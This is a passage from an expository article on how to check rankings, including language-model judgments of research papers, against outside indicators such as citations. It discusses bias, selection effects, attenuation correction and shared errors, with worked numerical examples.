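Ordinary differences in status seem to matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues varied the authors' country and university on abstracts rated by 4,147 scientists, and found little sign of bias. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), the prestige of the journal explained only 0.6% of the variation in experts' ratings of published papers. Hiding authors' names from voters is still an easy precaution.

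The indicator can also influence the votes. In an experiment from *Status drives how we cite* (2020), seeing citation counts lowered researchers' opinions of papers in the less-cited half and barely changed their opinions of the rest. If voters know how often a paper has been cited, agreement between votes and citations proves little.

*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to tell which way the flaws in an outside indicator bias a result. The researchers had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of papers submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its choices. The papers that this ranking would have accepted averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for those the conference accepted and 8.6 for a random selection. The comparison is unfair to the ranking, because acceptance brings publicity and therefore citations,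 and the conference had rejected many of the papers that the ranking would have accepted.

However, ten institutions supplied 37.2% of the model's top choices and only 26.7% of the conference's. The prompt didn't list authors, but the model may have favored topics or a writing style common at prestigious institutions, whose papers might attract citations anyway. That would make the ranking look better than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

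### Which items are in the comparison

A ranking can agree with an outside indicator on the items tested and still be wrong about the items its users need ranked. *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that models trained on Place Pulse 2.0 predict perceptions poorly in developing regions, so a good match with an indicator in New York would be little help to a city government in such a region.

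Agreement also depends on how much the items vary in quality. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had language models score ICLR submissions. On 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of reviewers' scores, the simplest method had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with those scores. On all 11,513 scored submissions, most of which were closer in quality, the correlation was 0.20.

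They also compared five methods with citations, using the 126 papers with complete data. For four of the five, the correlation was close to zero among accepted papers. These four methods could help separate likely acceptances from likely rejections, but there is no evidence that they can rank the accepted papers, which is what a prize committee would need.

A biased selection can also make raters seem less accurate than they are. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) tested how well review scores identify the most influential 1% of papers. Reviewers' scores ranked an influential paper above another paper 57.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best language model. But the test set included only influential papers that reviewers had either recognized or missed, and other papers that they had rated too highly. It left out the ordinary papers that reviewers had correctly rated low, so 57.3%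 is probably well below their accuracy on all submissions.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Even if all three conditions hold, random noise in the votes and the indicator makes them agree less. Reliability here means, as in comparative judgement, the share of a measure's variance that comes from real differences between items. Independent errors add to the variance of each measure but not to their covariance, so

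$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{votes}} \times R_{\text{indicator}}}$$

where the two *R*s are the reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.8, the ranking has a reliability of 0.7 and the indicator has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.56, or about 0.60. Statisticians call this attenuation. Dividing 0.60 by √0.56 corrects for it and gives back 0.8.

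The corrected figure applies to the ranking that unlimited votes would produce, but a city has to use the ranking it has. To judge that ranking, we should correct only for noise in the indicator, which gives 0.60 / √0.8 = 0.67.

The correction is unstable when the reliabilities are low or poorly known. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) corrected the correlation between two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. They did this separately for 100 classes of images, and in 70 of them the corrected correlation was impossible, with an absolute value above 1. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative.

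Li and Ni advise correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals to avoid overcorrecting. In simulations with 500 items, this more than halved the mean squared error compared with no correction. Across all 50,000 images, it raised the correlation from 0.64 to a plausible 0.88.

The formula also gives the maximum correlation with noisy ratings. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.093 when averaged by occupation, so the maximum is √0.093, or about 0.30. Given the interval reported for that reliability, the maximum could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40.

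Estimating the reliabilities carefully doesn't help if the votes and the indicator share errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows that shared errors can raise a correlation as well as lower it, and that adding more items doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a paper's score from votes is the sum of its quality, its author's fame and random noise, and its citations are the sum of the same quality and fame plus separate noise. All these parts are independent and have equal variance.

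The correlation between votes and citations is then 0.67. Each also has a reliability of 0.67, because fame would affect a fresh set of votes in the same way. The corrected correlation is 0.67 / 0.67 = 1, which looks like perfect agreement even though the vote scores correlate with quality at only 0.58.

### When the votes and the indicator favor different models

A model may do badly on held-out votes and well on an indicator because single votes are noisy. If its accuracy is close to the ceiling that this noise sets, the noise is enough to explain the poor result. If its accuracy is well below the ceiling, the model's rankings may reflect something that the raters missed, or they may share the indicator's faults, such as favoring fashionable topics.

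High accuracy on votes combined with a low correlation with the indicator suggests that the model has learned what raters think but that the indicator measures something else. The raters may also share a bias that the model has learned. An indicator can be too noisy to correlate well with anything, so it makes sense to check for this before choosing between these explanations.

One of Huang and Zhou's methods, in which a language model scores five papers together, is an example of the first pattern, with reviewers' scores in place of votes. It had a correlation of only 0.242 with the reviewers' scores but 0.380 with citations, the highest of the five methods. They tested whether it added anything to the reviewers' opinions with a partial correlation, which removes what two measures have in common with a third:

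$$r_{mc \cdot h} = \frac{r_{mc} - r_{mh}\, r_{ch}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mh}^2)(1 - r_{ch}^2)}}$$

The human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.568 with citations. Controlling for those scores, the partial correlation between the model's scores and citations is 0.304, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.46. The model's scores therefore seem to contain information about citations that the reviewers' scores lack. That information could be about quality, since an average of about four reviews misses some of it, or about which topics attract citations. The reviewers' scores still predicted citations better than any of the five methods did.

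The worse of two models can also agree more with an indicator, even if the indicator is fairly accurate. Suppose six papers, A to F, have true qualities of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. C and E have famous authors and get twenty citations per point of quality, while the others get ten. The first model makes two mistakes unrelated to fame, while the second overrates the papers by famous authors.

| | Order | Pairs that match true quality | Pairs that match citations |
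|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | C, A, B, E, D, F | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| First model | B, A, C, D, F, E | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Second model | C, A, E, B, D, F | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Citations get 80% of pairs right, yet the second model agrees with them far more than the first does. If famous names influenced the voters as well as the citations, the second model could also do better on held-out votes, and the two tests would seem to confirm each other.

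### Indicators that disagree

If two indicators both measured quality well, they would agree with each other. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict citations and journal standing for 998 quantum physics papers. To predict each indicator, they used the other one plus the same five features, including a paper's novelty and team size. On papers held out from training, the six features explained 74% of the variation in citations but only 17% of the variation in journal standing.

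The 74% may be inflated, because one of the features, disruptiveness, is partly a count of citations. Citations were among the features that predicted journal standing poorly, so the two indicators probably have little in common in this set, and a ranking that did well on one could easily do badly on the other. Huang and Zhou similarly got three different orders when they ranked their five methods by agreement with reviewers' scores, with citations and with the conference's decisions.

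Measures of deprivation can disagree just as badly. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski, 2026) builds an index for the country's 80 municipalities. Half of the index is distance to services such as schools and hospitals, and the other half is census data on education, employment and housing. The paper compares this index with two other deprivation indices.

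| Compared with | People covered | Places | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Multidimensional Poverty Index | Individuals in a household survey | 8 regions | 0.08 |
| Index from local fieldwork | 152 people on welfare | 8 municipalities | 0.19 |

With only eight regions, rho has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and a single region can change it a lot. Leaving out the capital region raises it from 0.08 to 0.38. The Global index also counts only 0.4% of the population as poor, so its order of regions may depend on a few families. The census tables used for the new index don't show which deprivations affect the same households, so for every pair of regions, the data are consistent with either one being poorer.

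The two measures disagree partly because they cover different people. In Chair, a municipality in the capital, the new index puts poverty close to zero and ranks the municipality 77th of 80, but the fieldwork classified 72.2% of the welfare recipients interviewed there as deprived. Both can be right, because an area can have few poor households while most of its welfare recipients are deprived. A ranking learned from votes could agree with either measure, depending on whether voters pictured the typical household or the poorest ones.

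### Indicators already used to build or test the model

A model trained to predict citations also learns their biases. In the example above, training on citations would push a model toward the second model's order, because the labels include the extra citations of C and E. Testing on new papers doesn't solve this, since famous authors get extra citations on those papers too. So when Tong and colleagues test their model on the citations of later papers, its accuracy isn't independent evidence that it recognizes good research.

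If an indicator such as citation count is used to choose the test pairs, and every pair has one paper with many citations and one with few, the accuracy doesn't measure how well the model ranks papers with similar counts. This selection also favors papers whose counts are extreme partly by luck. Picking the best of twenty versions of a model by their agreement with an indicator makes that agreement weaker as independent evidence, because the best score will be partly due to chance.

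The overlap is harder to notice when the indicator is part of a larger score. In SciTaste-Bench, citations make up 29.5% of a paper's "gold-standard" score and journal standing makes up 15.3%, so agreement between that score and citations is partly guaranteed. Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski avoided this overlap when they checked their index against official statistics by excluding other census figures on education, employment and housing, because the index already includes those conditions.

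### Getting stronger evidence

Several indicators help if they have different faults. Fame may affect both citations and news coverage, so agreement with both is little better evidence than agreement with one. Ratings by experts who don't know the authors' names would add more.

Researchers can also control for a suspected shared cause by comparing only papers by the same author, as Tong and colleagues did in one test, or by calculating a partial correlation. A partial correlation removes only as much of the cause as they can measure, so a crude measure of fame leaves some of fame's effect behind. It can also remove too much, because some people are famous for doing good work, and controlling for fame then removes part of the quality that the ranking was meant to measure.

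A small sample judged by experts is often the best check, especially if it concentrates on disagreements. *LLM-REVal* (2025) took the 15 pairs in which language-model reviewers most favored a machine-written paper over a human-written one, and had two people judge each pair. They chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3% of the time. Thirty judgments are too few to show that people prefer the human-written papers, but they do show that these two judges didn't share the reviewers' preference.

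The same approach works for choosing between two scoring models, because only the pairs on which they disagree can show which is better. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of all pairs, and experts side with the better model on 60% of those. About 200 expert judgments on such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 1,000 judgments on pairs drawn at random.

Finally, researchers should say in advance what result they expect, because almost any correlation can be explained afterwards. Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski, who give their predictions before their results, expected municipalities with more people over 65 to score lower on the census half of their index, because its education and employment measures count only people of working or school age. The correlation was −0.58. Without that explanation, a reader might have taken this negative correlation as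 a sign that the index was wrong.

All eight of the researchers' predictions about the direction of a correlation were correct, though three of the correlations were no larger than about 0.1. The predictions also overlap, since places with older populations tend to have more deaths and fewer births. Readers can't tell whether the researchers made the predictions before seeing the data. Registering predictions publicly before the analysis, as Nielsen and colleagues did for their experiment, removes that doubt.
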